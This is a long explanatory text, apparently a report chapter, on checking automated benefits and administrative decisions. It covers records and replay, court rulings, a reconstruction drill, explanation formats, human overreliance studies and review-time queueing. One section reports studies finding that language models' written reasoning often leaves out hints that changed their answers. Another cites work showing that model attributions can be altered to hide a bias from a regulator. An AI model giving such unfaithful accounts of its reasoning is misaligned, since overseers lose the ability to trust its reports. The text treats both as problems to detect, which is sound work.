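A successful replay is good evidence that the record is complete and that the output came from the system. It does not show which facts mattered or whether the rule was right. Arkansas replaced nurses' home visits with an algorithm that, as Calo and Citron report, reduced an amputee's care because he had "no foot problems". Replaying that decision would have produced the same reduction. Colorado's benefits software applied income and asset limits that no law authorised, and so ended breast cancer patients' Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Someone had to compare the rule with the law to find that error.

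With some models, even staff with full access can explain little beyond what a replay shows. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) quotes a 2020 judgment of the Hague District Court on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. The judgment cites official advice that the user of a self-learning system does not understand why it finds a link, and that a public body relying even partly on such a system cannot properly justify its decisions.

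That advice may underrate what staff can learn by experiment. Anyone who can rerun a case can also rerun it with one fact changed. In the invented claim, that would show the effect of the missing specialist evidence. The test works even on a random forest that nobody can read, although it shows only whether the fact matters in this case, not why. With a language model, a single changed run proves little, because the output might have differed even if the file had stayed the same. The tester has to run both versions of the file many times and compare how often each result appears.

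### What courts did when the record was missing

In May 2017 the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled on permits for farms whose nitrogen emissions could damage protected nature reserves. The authorities had calculated the effects with a program called AERIUS. Although AERIUS was open source and came with 190 factsheets, the court found that the process risked being a "black box" to outsiders, because they could not trace all the choices, data and assumptions behind it. *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019) lists ten of the gaps. For instance, the ministers had not shown how they arrived at the share of farms they expected to close, and the calculations behind an exemption for very small emissions were missing.

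The court could not judge whether the permits were lawful. It held that the ministers must publish the choices, data and assumptions fully, in good time and without waiting for a request, and it required them to fill the gaps. Ministers also cannot withhold such data because there is too much of it. Benhadi describes an earlier case about a ring road in Groningen, in which the minister had left the coordinates out of a noise report, partly because there were so many, and an expert could not reproduce the calculation without them. The court said the minister could have supplied them digitally or told people where to inspect them.

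The Dutch Supreme Court applied the same principle to property tax in August 2018. A municipality had valued a vicarage with a computer model that used a table of land prices. It refused to give the taxpayer the table during the objection procedure, arguing that its staff could not yet look it up in the software. An Advocate General later recalled in *ECLI:NL:PHR:2023:1012* (Rechtspraak.nl, 2023) that the official could at first only refer to the computer for the prices per square metre.

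The Supreme Court accepted that a public body need not produce documents it cannot consult. But it held that a body which decides wholly or partly by an automated process must make the choices, data and assumptions behind the decision available for checking, even if no document contains them yet. The municipality had to pay the taxpayer's legal costs. *Van black box naar glass box* (2023) explains that the valuation still stood because comparable properties supported it.

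Later courts have followed this pattern, though not consistently. AlgorithmWatch's *Dutch city uses algorithm to assess home value* covers a case from Castricum, where the municipality could not explain how it had valued a house at 320,000 euros. The Amsterdam court of appeal ordered the municipality to pay costs but upheld the valuation because it matched nearby sales, even though no one had reconstructed how it was made. Marlies van Eck, a legal scholar, objected that breaking the Supreme Court's principle now had no legal consequences. Her objection has merit, since a large municipality can easily afford a costs order.

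*Van black box naar glass box* summarises two 2022 rulings by the Arnhem-Leeuwarden court of appeal that give public bodies conflicting guidance. In May, the court held that lacking the means to send the data did not excuse a municipality, because that was its own organisational choice. In July, it held that a municipality need not provide information it does not have. The July ruling gives public bodies an incentive to keep less information, so an office should plan to meet the standard set in May.

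In Idaho, the missing information was what had changed from one year to the next. The state sets an annual budget for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who receive care at home or in the community through Medicaid. An assessor fills in a form about the person's needs, and a spreadsheet called the budget tool adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, a 2016 opinion by federal judge Winmill, gives the example of a woman whose budget started at $24,476.75. The tool subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments.

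People whose budgets fell in 2011 received the form and the calculation but no explanation of the reduction. A budget can fall because the assessor ticked a different box or because the department assigned less money to the same box. A participant needs both years' forms and both versions of the tool to find out which happened. The judge wrote in a 2014 ruling, quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*, that the notice gave "nothing more than the general explanation" that several factors may have affected the budget.

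The court had already restored the original plaintiffs' services in 2012. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Preliminary Injunction*, which both sides agreed to, also ordered the department to give participants, on request, the unaltered spreadsheets used for their budgets, every earlier version it held, and their own assessment forms. The order lists seven versions of the tool. Two date from 16 and 20 July 2009, and the newest has no version number. Without the right file, nobody could be sure of recalculating a July 2009 budget correctly.

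The lawsuit also exposed errors in the data behind the tool, which recalculating a budget would not have revealed. The department had built the tool from 3,512 participants' records and had to discard about 37% of them as plainly erroneous. Many of the rest had faults too, including one with a budget of $24 million. A department therefore needs to keep the data behind a model as well as the model. In 2016 the court held that the department "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" and ordered more safeguards, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. A settlement that year required a new system. The ACLU, which represents the participants, says on its case page, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, that Idaho has yet to introduce a fair one, and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

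In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the record existed but a private company held it. The company calculated teachers' scores from pupils' test results, and the district used those scores as grounds for dismissal. The company treated its formulas and code as trade secrets, so teachers could not recalculate their scores. The district had also told teachers that correcting one score would mean rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would cost money and might change their colleagues' scores. A federal judge found that teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores and allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. The parties settled later that year, before the court had ordered any remedy, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify. A public body that buys a scoring system can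 avoid this problem by requiring access to the model and the data in the contract.

### Working notes and reasons in Canadian visa cases

According to *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), Canada's immigration department has used Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel, since 2018. Chinook condenses visa applications into simplified views so that officers can decide faster. The department maintains that Chinook is not AI and does not make decisions. But the tool still determines much of what an officer sees, so a record of the case should include the view it produced.

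In *Ocran* (2022), the department told the Federal Court that it did not keep officers' working notes from Chinook, but recorded the decision and reasons in its main case system. Deleting rough notes is defensible if the final reasons are full. Immigration lawyers complained, however, that officers sometimes relied on Chinook's condensed information and that refusals used standard templates that seemed "very generic". If the reasons could fit almost any applicant and the notes are gone, no one can later show what the officer considered.

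Das and colleagues studied a separate system that sorts applications for temporary visas by risk. They compared the department's published impact assessment and an outside review of it with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The official documents emphasised transparency, but applicants could not tell from what they received how the department had decided; they compared outcomes with one another and guessed at the criteria. The study shows that publishing a description of a system does little to help applicants understand what happened to their own applications. It cannot establish how common this problem is, because people who post on Reddit may be more confused or dissatisfied than other applicants.

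### A reconstruction drill

A department can look for gaps in its records before an appeal exposes them. It picks a closed case at random and asks an official who did not work on it to reconstruct the recommendation from the record. This official may not use the live system, call the supplier or speak to the official who handled the case. A colleague times each step. For the invented claim, the department might allow 25 minutes in all.

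1. Find the record and the versions it names (3 minutes). If model 3.2 is missing, the department has overwritten it, failed to label it or left it with the supplier.
2. Match each input to its source (10 minutes). An input without a page number is one that nobody can check. The official should find "none" next to an empty text for page 31. If the record contains only "none", the department is storing the system's conclusions without the material behind them.
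3. Recalculate the score (5 minutes). The total should be 0.90 and the score 0.71. Any other result means that the stored inputs or model are not the ones that ran, or that the record leaves out a step between the file and the numbers.
4. Apply the threshold (1 minute). If 0.71 does not lead to "refuse", someone moved the threshold without recording it, or another rule intervened.
5. Rebuild the first official's screen (3 minutes). If this fails, nobody can tell whether the official overlooked the warning about page 31 or never saw it.
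6. State what the first official did and why (3 minutes). If the record holds only the word "accepted", the department has no evidence of a review.

If a language model wrote a summary, the second official should use step 3 to trace each statement in the stored summary to a stored passage, not try to generate the summary again.

The second official passes by arriving at 0.71, reproducing the mistake. Someone who gets 0.60 has read page 31 correctly but has not reconstructed the recommendation. If every step succeeds but the drill takes two hours, the record is complete but too scattered to use, and the department should bring its parts together. If the official needs a technician's help, the technician's time counts too. The department should also repeat the drill on a case that is two years old, because old model versions tend to disappear when the department updates its software or changes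 supplier.

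## Choosing an explanation that the official can check

In the reconstruction drill, a colleague has 25 minutes and the whole record. The official who signs the decision often has less time and sees only what is on the screen, so the department has to decide what to put there. It can show a trace of the rules the software applied, a points scorecard, a feature attribution that divides the score among the facts, a counterfactual naming a change that would alter the result, or a written rationale with links to the file.

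To see how they differ, suppose the statistical model in the invented claim uses only three facts, with the weights in the table. A higher total favours refusal.

| Item | Weight | Points | Recorded in this claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.30 | 3 | Applies to every claim |
| Assessor finds that the claimant can walk more than 50 metres | 1.00 | 10 | Yes |
| Doctor reports difficulty walking | −0.40 | −4 | Yes |
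| Specialist evidence of a severe walking limit | −0.50 | −5 | None |

The total is 0.30 + 1.00 − 0.40 = 0.90, which gives the score of 0.71. The entry "none" is the mistake caused by the poor scan of page 31.

### Rule traces and points scorecards

A rule trace lists the rules the software applied, in order, with the values it used. The software writes the list as it runs, so the trace is faithful. If the department used coded rules instead of a score, the trace for this claim might have three lines: no specialist evidence, so use the assessor's finding; the assessor finds more than 50 metres; refuse the claim. The official checks each value against the file and each rule against the guidance.

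The trace leaves out the rules that did not apply and does not show whether the rules are lawful. A trace from Colorado's benefits software would have shown the unauthorised asset limits working as programmed. A trace can also mislead because each line follows logically from the one before, so a wrong value at the top passes through without looking odd. Where a coded rule only compares a score with a threshold, the trace may be accurate but almost useless, such as "refuse because 0.71 is above 0.65".

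People take longer to check long traces and make more mistakes with them. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 participants to work out a model's output by hand and to predict how it would change if an input changed. Participants became less accurate as the number of operations in the model rose.

A points scorecard turns a model's weights into whole numbers, here by multiplying them by ten. The claim scores 3 + 10 − 4 = 9 points, and the software recommends refusal at 7 or more. With specialist evidence it would score 4. The official can do the sum in seconds and spends most of the checking time comparing the three facts with the file. The card doesn't show the reasons for the point values or anything that has no points, such as the fact that a claimant's walking varies from day to day. The card should be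 the model that makes the recommendation, because a simple card shown next to a more complex model can disagree with it near the threshold.

Making a scorecard easy to follow does not make it easy to correct. In the large Microsoft experiment, the model priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high, and people who could see the model's workings corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The difference almost disappeared when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. A benefits department could use similar notes. For example, if the claim form mentions a hospital specialist but the card lists "none" for specialist evidence, the software could show the two facts side by side.

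### Feature attribution

A feature attribution takes the difference between this claim's total and the average total and divides it among the claim's facts. The official usually sees a bar chart of how much each fact pushed the claim towards refusal or away from it. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's gains fairly among its members. The software starts from the average claim, reveals this claim's facts one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected total. It then averages each fact's changes over every possible order of revealing the facts.

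In an additive model with independent inputs, the order makes no difference. Before the software reveals a fact, the expected total includes the fact's weight times its average value. Afterwards, it includes the weight times the actual value. The Shapley value is therefore:

contribution = weight × (value in this claim − average value)

A fact has the value 1 if present and 0 if absent, so its average is the share of past claims that have it.

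| Fact | Weight | This claim | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor finds more than 50 metres | 1.00 | 1 | 0.40 | +0.60 |
| Doctor reports difficulty walking | −0.40 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.10 |
| Specialist evidence | −0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | +0.20 |

The average claim has a total of 0.30 + 0.40 − 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.20. The three contributions add up to 0.70, which brings the total to 0.90.

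These numbers are correct, but they could mislead the official. Correcting "none" to "yes" for specialist evidence would lower the total by the full weight of 0.50, from 0.90 to 0.40. That is below the refusal threshold of 0.62, so the recommendation would be reversed. But the attribution shows the lack of specialist evidence contributing only 0.20, and the official might conclude that it cannot have decided the claim, because the total without it would still be 0.70. The attribution compares the claim with an average claim, whereas the official needs to compare it with what the file really contains.

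The contribution also depends on which claims are used for the average. If the department compared the claim only with approved claims, and 80% of those had specialist evidence, the same missing evidence would contribute +0.40.

When inputs are correlated, the order in which the software reveals them changes how much each appears to contribute. Suppose the software also records whether the assessor worked by telephone, and the model gives this fact a weight of zero. Half of all assessments are by telephone. Assessors find that the claimant can walk more than 50 metres in 60% of telephone assessments and in 20% of the others, and this woman's assessment was by telephone. If the software reveals the telephone first, the expected value of the assessor's finding rises from 0.40 to 0.60, which adds 0.20 to the expected total. The finding then adds the remaining 0.40. In the opposite order, the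 finding adds 0.60 and the telephone adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, the telephone contributes +0.10 and the finding +0.50, even though the model doesn't use the telephone.

Some attribution software avoids this result by filling in the unrevealed facts as if they were independent. The formula above then still holds for an additive model, but with a complex model the software has to score imaginary claims that combine facts no real claim would, such as one from a claimant who never leaves a wheelchair and walks a kilometre to the assessment. The model had no such claims to learn from, so its scores for them mean little. An official cannot tell from a bar chart which method produced it.

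In complex models, the effect of one fact can also depend on another. Suppose a random forest lowers the total by 0.50 only if there is specialist evidence and it is less than a year old. Compared with a claim that has neither, each of these facts gets a contribution of −0.25. An official would reasonably expect the claimant's total to rise by 0.25 if one of them no longer held, but it would rise by 0.50. Exact contributions also become slow to calculate, since 20 yes-or-no facts have more than a million combinations, so the software usually estimates them from a sample.

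A supplier can even change the chart without changing the decisions much. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) showed that further training can drastically alter a neural network's attributions while barely affecting its accuracy. A developer could use such training to hide a bias from a regulator.

An official can read an attribution in seconds but has no practical way to check whether it accurately describes how the model works. An attribution is most useful when it highlights something absurd. Fok and Weld give the example of a lung cancer tool whose explanation for a diagnosis highlights a mark outside the lung. A benefits official should be similarly alarmed to see a claimant's postcode at the top of an attribution chart.

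### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a particular fact that would change the result. The software finds one by changing facts and rerunning the model, and many tools look for the smallest change that moves the score across the threshold. In the invented claim, adding specialist evidence would move the score across the threshold, and so would reversing the assessor's finding, which would give a score of about 0.48.

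The counterfactual gives the official something definite to look for. The official also doesn't have to do the "what if" calculation that participants in the study by Slack and colleagues found harder as the model grew. But the counterfactual doesn't establish which version of the fact is true, and it leaves out every other change that would have had the same effect. If the tool mentioned only the assessor's finding, the official would check the assessor's report, see that the software had recorded it correctly, and might then sign the refusal. The wording "Specialist evidence would change this result" can also suggest that the claimant didn't send any, when the software was at fault.

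Counterfactuals also work for language models, but only with repeated runs. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds odd behaviour in a language model, edits the prompt and compares 30 responses to each version. In one case, a short computer program used the names "max" and "min" misleadingly, and Google's Gemma-3-27B misread it in 26 of 30 responses. When the system changed the names to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

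An investigation of this kind involves 5 to 15 experiments and costs one or two dollars. It is too slow for an official with a queue, but a department could afford it for a sample of cases. The department could, for example, replace a poor scan with typed text and count how many more summaries mention the specialist. Tools that read a model's internal activity were less useful. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI system three such tools and asked it to predict the effect of an edit. None of them made its predictions more accurate than when it read only the conversation.

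### Written rationales with links to the file

A language model can draft reasons in ordinary prose and attach a page number to each fact. For the invented claim it might produce this:

> The assessor found that the claimant can walk more than 50 metres (page 22). Her doctor reports difficulty walking (page 14). There is no specialist evidence. On balance, the assessor's report deserves more weight.

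An official can check the first two sentences in a minute or two by opening the pages they cite. The third doesn't point to a page, so the official has to search the file to check it. The last gives a view on how to weigh the evidence. The official can weigh the evidence themselves, but nothing in the file could show that this view led to the software's recommendation.

A sentence is checkable if it points to something in the file or the rules that could prove it wrong. A department can ask its supplier for rationales made up mostly of such sentences. It should also ask for a list of the pages the software could not read, since omissions are the main weakness of this format. Every link in the draft above could be correct while the draft leaves out page 31.

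When there are several possible outcomes, the rationale needs to cover each of them. Fok and Weld illustrate this with the task of finding the nearest of three exits from a maze. A highlighted path to one exit shows that the path exists, but not that it is the shortest. They expect that people would do better if they saw the shortest path to each exit. Similarly, if a benefit has a lower, a middle and a higher rate, an official cannot tell from the reasons for the middle rate whether the claimant qualifies for the higher one.

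A good draft also makes it tempting to skip the case file. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses Nevada's plan to have generative AI draft rulings on unemployment-benefit appeals from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would review each draft, and the state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. Pasquale asks whether the tool will simply supply plausible reasons for referees to rubber-stamp. In five minutes, a referee could open a few links but could not search a hearing transcript for testimony that the draft left out.

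Pasquale also cites an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*, which held that a minister with a statutory duty to consider people's representations could not rely on a summary of them. Officials under a similar duty would have to follow the links and read the documents, however good the draft.

### Whether a language model's stated reasoning is faithful

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a department might want to show this text to the official. Researchers test whether the text is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the answers. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful account should mention the hint.

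Anthropic ran such a test in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Accounts that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed account may still omit what changed the answer. Young (2026) repeated the test in *Lie to Me* on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models were least likely to mention the hint when it was an earlier answer, doing so in 35.5% of the cases where they had followed it. In casework, a note of a previous refusal could influence a model in the same way.

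These rates are approximate. Young reports that three automatic ways of classifying the same responses gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The models tested are also older than those on sale at the end of 2026. Since the results vary widely between models, a department should ask for figures on the model it uses.

Officials may see only the final answer, which can leave out influences that the model mentioned in its reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint and searched the reasoning and answers for words related to the hint. Such words appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in another 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the best result in the other test, left the hint out of its answer in 92.5% of cases after mentioning it in its reasoning. Searching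 for words such as "source" or "pattern" is a crude test, but a gap of this size is unlikely to come from the method alone.

Researchers have also looked for this problem without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions, though less of it in models trained to reason at length. Karvonen and colleagues found further examples in 2026. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in a written step and then reach the right answer without mentioning the correction.

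*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to reflect how it reached its answer when it cannot do the task without working through the steps. The paper also cites evidence that models may keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. An official therefore has more reason to trust the written steps of a long benefit calculation than a paragraph on why one medical report outweighs another.

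Suppliers who say they have trained a model to be more faithful should name the measure they used, because *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that two main kinds of faithfulness measure are related but not interchangeable.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not settle whether the official should sign. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between how faithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct. An explanation can accurately state that the model relied on the assessor even if the model's answer about the claimant is wrong. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, it matters more whether the official can verify the answer than whether the explanation is faithful. An invented reason can still help if it happens to lead the official to the page needed to check the answer.

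Their argument holds for an official deciding a single claim, but a public body has wider duties. It may have to tell the claimant what procedure it actually applied, and it has to notice unfair patterns. Suppose a model tends to recommend refusal for anyone with a previous refusal, but the explanation it produces is always walking distance. Officials could check the walking distance in each file, find the reason defensible in most borderline cases, and never discover that a previous refusal makes the model more likely to recommend another. A faithful explanation would reveal this, and so would an audit that reruns the claims with the previous refusals removed. The audit does not depend on the model's explanations.

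### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Explanations often make people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it is right. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 participants, who judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people on the chosen examples, so neither relying on it nor ignoring it was enough to do well. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that had most influenced the answer.

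On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights reached 88%, not a significant difference. In general, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, highlights improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, possibly because people could easily spot its mistakes.

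Professionals can also be misled. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. The researchers made up the recommendations, a third of which were deliberately wrong, and scored each choice from 0 to 1 against five experts' ratings.

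| What the clinician saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Correct recommendation (all explanation types) | 0.384 |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong recommendation, with four facts from the patient's history | 0.262 |
| Wrong recommendation, with prescribing rules of thumb | 0.327 |

Clinicians did significantly worse with a wrong recommendation and patient facts than with no recommendation. This does not prove that the facts themselves did harm, because the gap between 0.298 and 0.262 was not significant. Clinicians may have done better with rules of thumb because they could compare the rules with the patient, but that difference was not significant either. Correct recommendations barely improved their choices, although following every recommendation would have scored 0.667, so the clinicians did not simply defer to the software.

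Explanations did reduce overreliance in an experiment that made errors easy to find. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 participants, who had to choose the true exit of a maze from four options. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The explanation highlighted the AI's path, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. Seeing the path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, participants who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers.

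The format mattered as much as the content. Some participants got the same path as written directions ("left, up, right") and accepted wrong answers as often as people who got no explanation. To check an answer, they would have had to trace the directions across the maze step by step. When the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.

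Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. An official's incentives are more complicated, and targets may reward speed, but the conclusion suggests that highlighting the 20-metre finding on an image of page 31 would work better than describing it in a paragraph at the side of the screen.

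Newer experiments mostly confirm that explanations persuade people without making them better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. They did not reliably change how often participants rejected wrong advice, which was 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people followed an AI's predictions more often when a language model added a neutral explanation, but more persuasive wording did not increase this further. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), longer explanations have made people more confident in AI answers without helping them tell right from wrong.

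Experience with AI may offer some protection. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), wrong suggestions with text explanations misled people who had no AI experience 73.3% of the time and people who had some 36.9% of the time. Experience did not help in the same way with bar charts, which misled the experienced group 59.0% of the time. In the antidepressant study, clinicians who knew more about machine learning followed the recommendations less but chose less accurately.

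An experiment on fact-checking comes closer to casework, because participants could open the documents behind the AI's verdict. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims each, with a verdict, a confidence figure and two source documents. Some also got an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. With or without an explanation, participants most often named the documents as the most useful source of information. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed weak.

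These are participants' own reports of what helped, which is weaker evidence than a count of the errors they caught. In pilot sessions with no time limit, people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task and allowed five minutes per claim. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people opened links to outside sources only 22% to 28% of the time. A department should therefore display the relevant page next to the reason instead of linking to it.

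The EDPS recommends that systems provide confidence scores and a clear rationale so that operators can judge whether the logic is sound. The experiments only partly support this advice. Confidence scores did as well as explanations in the study by Bansal and colleagues, and a clear rationale can make a wrong answer more convincing. Most of the participants were online volunteers doing short tasks, so it is unknown how large these effects would be in a benefits office. But departments have little reason to assume that a clearer explanation will by itself help officials catch more mistakes.

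### Choosing by the time it takes to find an error

A department should prefer the explanation that most reduces the time an official needs to find an error. In the invented claim, suppose the official takes half a minute to read a page and ten seconds to skim one for a particular kind of letter. Reading from the beginning, they would reach page 31 after about 15 minutes. If a counterfactual mentions specialist evidence, they know what to skim for and can reach the page in about five minutes. With a note that the software could not read page 31, they can turn straight to that page and read it in half a minute.

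The best explanation depends on the error.

| Error | Explanation likely to expose it fastest | What the official checks |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer entered the walking test as 500 metres instead of 50 | Rule trace | The rule against the guidance |
| Specialist evidence adds points towards refusal instead of removing them | Points scorecard | Whether each item counts in the right direction |
| The model relies on the claimant's postcode | Feature attribution | The largest contributions |
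| The software missed a document | Counterfactual with a list of unread pages | The unread pages |
| A language model invented a fact | Written rationale with the source page displayed | The fact against the page |

A link to Kémy Adé's own job description, for instance, would have exposed the robot panels in seconds.

Showing all five explanations would bring back the overload that made people miss the extra bathrooms. Officials also have to read explanations when the recommendation is right, which will be most of the time if the system works well. The department can start from the errors its system makes most often or that harm claimants most, and show the one or two explanations that expose them. A specialist can find a wrongly coded rule once for all claims before the system goes live, so officials do not need to look for one in every file. Missing documents differ from case to case,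 so the official's screen should prioritize unread pages and the facts that would change the result.

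## Calculating the time needed and the time available

A note that points to page 31 saves the official a long search, but the official still has to read the page, compare it with the rule and write down a reason. Before the system goes live, a manager can calculate how much time this takes and how much time the office's workload allows.

### The minutes one review takes

Reading time is the easiest part to estimate. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At 300 words a page, the claimant's 40-page file contains 12,000 words and takes about 50 minutes to read. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so one official might need 40 minutes and another almost 70. Older adults and people reading in a second language read more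 slowly.

The earlier comparison of explanations assumed a pace of half a minute a page, or 600 words a minute. That is close to an older estimate, cited by Brysbaert, of 650 words a minute for scanning a text for particular words. At 600 words a minute, an official might spot a hospital's letterhead but would not take in what the specialist wrote. An official who read the file from the beginning instead of scanning it would reach page 31 after 38 minutes, not 15.

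Few offices could afford a full reading of every claim. Suppose instead that the screen directs the official to five pages: two from the claim form, the doctor's letter, the assessor's finding and the unread page 31. The calculation is then:

time needed = (pages × words per page / reading speed) + rule + second source + reasons

| Step | Guided check (minutes) | Full reading (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
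| Read 5 pages or all 40 | 6 | 50 |
| Compare the facts with the rule | 5 | 5 |
| Check a disputed fact against a second source | 4 | 4 |
| Write reasons | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 64 |

Only the reading speed comes from research. The page length and the other times are assumptions, and a department should replace them with its own measurements. If the software does not list page 31 as unread, an official doing the guided check can spend the full 20 minutes and still miss the specialist's report. Officials therefore need permission to take 64 minutes when they have reason to doubt the list.

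### The minutes the office has

Suppose the office receives 360 claims a day and has 12 officials, each with 360 minutes a day for casework after meetings, training and breaks.

time available = officials × usable minutes / cases = 12 × 360 / 360 = 12 minutes

If each review takes 20 minutes, the office can complete 216 a day, and the backlog grows by 144. After 20 working days, 2,880 claims are waiting. Clearing them would take the whole office more than 13 days even if no new claims arrived.

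Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as a condition: the number of cases multiplied by the review time per case must not exceed the reviewers' total time. Naito presents it as an uncalibrated hypothesis, so each office has to supply its own numbers. Here the office has 4,320 minutes and needs 7,200, which covers 60% of the work. The shortfall has to show up somewhere:

- The backlog grows if every claim gets 20 minutes.
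- The depth of review falls if the office clears all 360 claims in 12 minutes each. The official has to drop eight minutes of work, for instance the second source and most of the written reasons.
- The share of cases reviewed falls if the office keeps to 20 minutes and allows no backlog. The other 144 decisions then go out on the software's recommendation alone.

Of these, the depth of a review is the easiest to cut without anyone noticing. Weekly figures show a backlog and the log shows a missing review, but a signature looks the same after a 12-minute review as after a 20-minute one. Naito cites research on American patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

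If an office reviews a smaller share of cases, it has to decide which ones go unreviewed. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows mathematically that if an agency serves groups strictly in order of priority, the lowest-ranked groups get nothing once the resource runs out. The paper's examples include housing, but the same applies to officials' time. If the office ranked claims by the size of the award, claimants with small awards might never get a review.

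### Why queues grow before the office is full

To review all 360 claims at 20 minutes each, the office needs 7,200 minutes a day, or 20 officials. Even 20 would be too few, because they would have no spare time. The share of the available time that incoming work takes up is called utilisation, and waiting times rise steeply as it approaches 100%. For one official with one queue, a simple formula gives the average time from a claim's arrival to the end of its review:

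W = t / (1 − utilisation)

If the average review time *t* is 20 minutes, a claim spends 20 / 0.20 = 100 minutes in the system at 80% utilisation and 20 / 0.05 = 400 minutes at 95%. These are working minutes, so 400 is more than a full day of casework.

| Utilisation | One official, own queue (minutes) | Twelve officials, shared queue (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20 |
| 80% | 100 | 23 |
| 90% | 200 | 31 |
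| 95% | 400 | 47 |
| 99% | 2,000 | 180 |

An official who takes 20 minutes per claim can review 18 a day. About 14 claims arrive each day at 80% utilisation, and about 17 at 95%. Those three extra claims quadruple the time each claim spends in the system, because they cut the official's spare time from 72 minutes a day to 18. If one claim takes 64 minutes instead of 20, an official at 80% catches up within a day. An official at 95% needs about two and a half days, during which another long claim may well arrive. Quiet periods do not make up for this, because an official with an empty queue cannot review claims that have not arrived yet.

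The formula assumes that claims arrive at random but at a steady average rate, that nobody withdraws a claim, and that utilisation stays below 100%. It also assumes that review times vary widely, with a standard deviation equal to their average. It gives a long-run average, so it does not describe any particular week. The last column of the table keeps these assumptions but lets twelve officials share a queue. Waits are much shorter there because each claim goes to the first official who is free, but they also climb steeply as utilisation nears 100%.

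With 12 officials and 360 claims, utilisation is 167%, so the queue keeps growing and the formula does not apply. With 25 officials, utilisation would be 80%. A shared queue might work with 22 officials, at 91% utilisation, but two absences would raise that to 100%.

The load may also grow. If the number of claims and the review time per claim each rise by 5% a year, the total load rises by just over 10% a year (1.05 × 1.05 = 1.1025). An office at 80% of capacity would then be full in a little over two years. Naito is concerned about fields such as patents, where anyone may submit and generative AI makes submitting easy. The number of people who might qualify limits benefit claims more tightly, but claimants can use the same tools to write longer claims.

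### What an average hides

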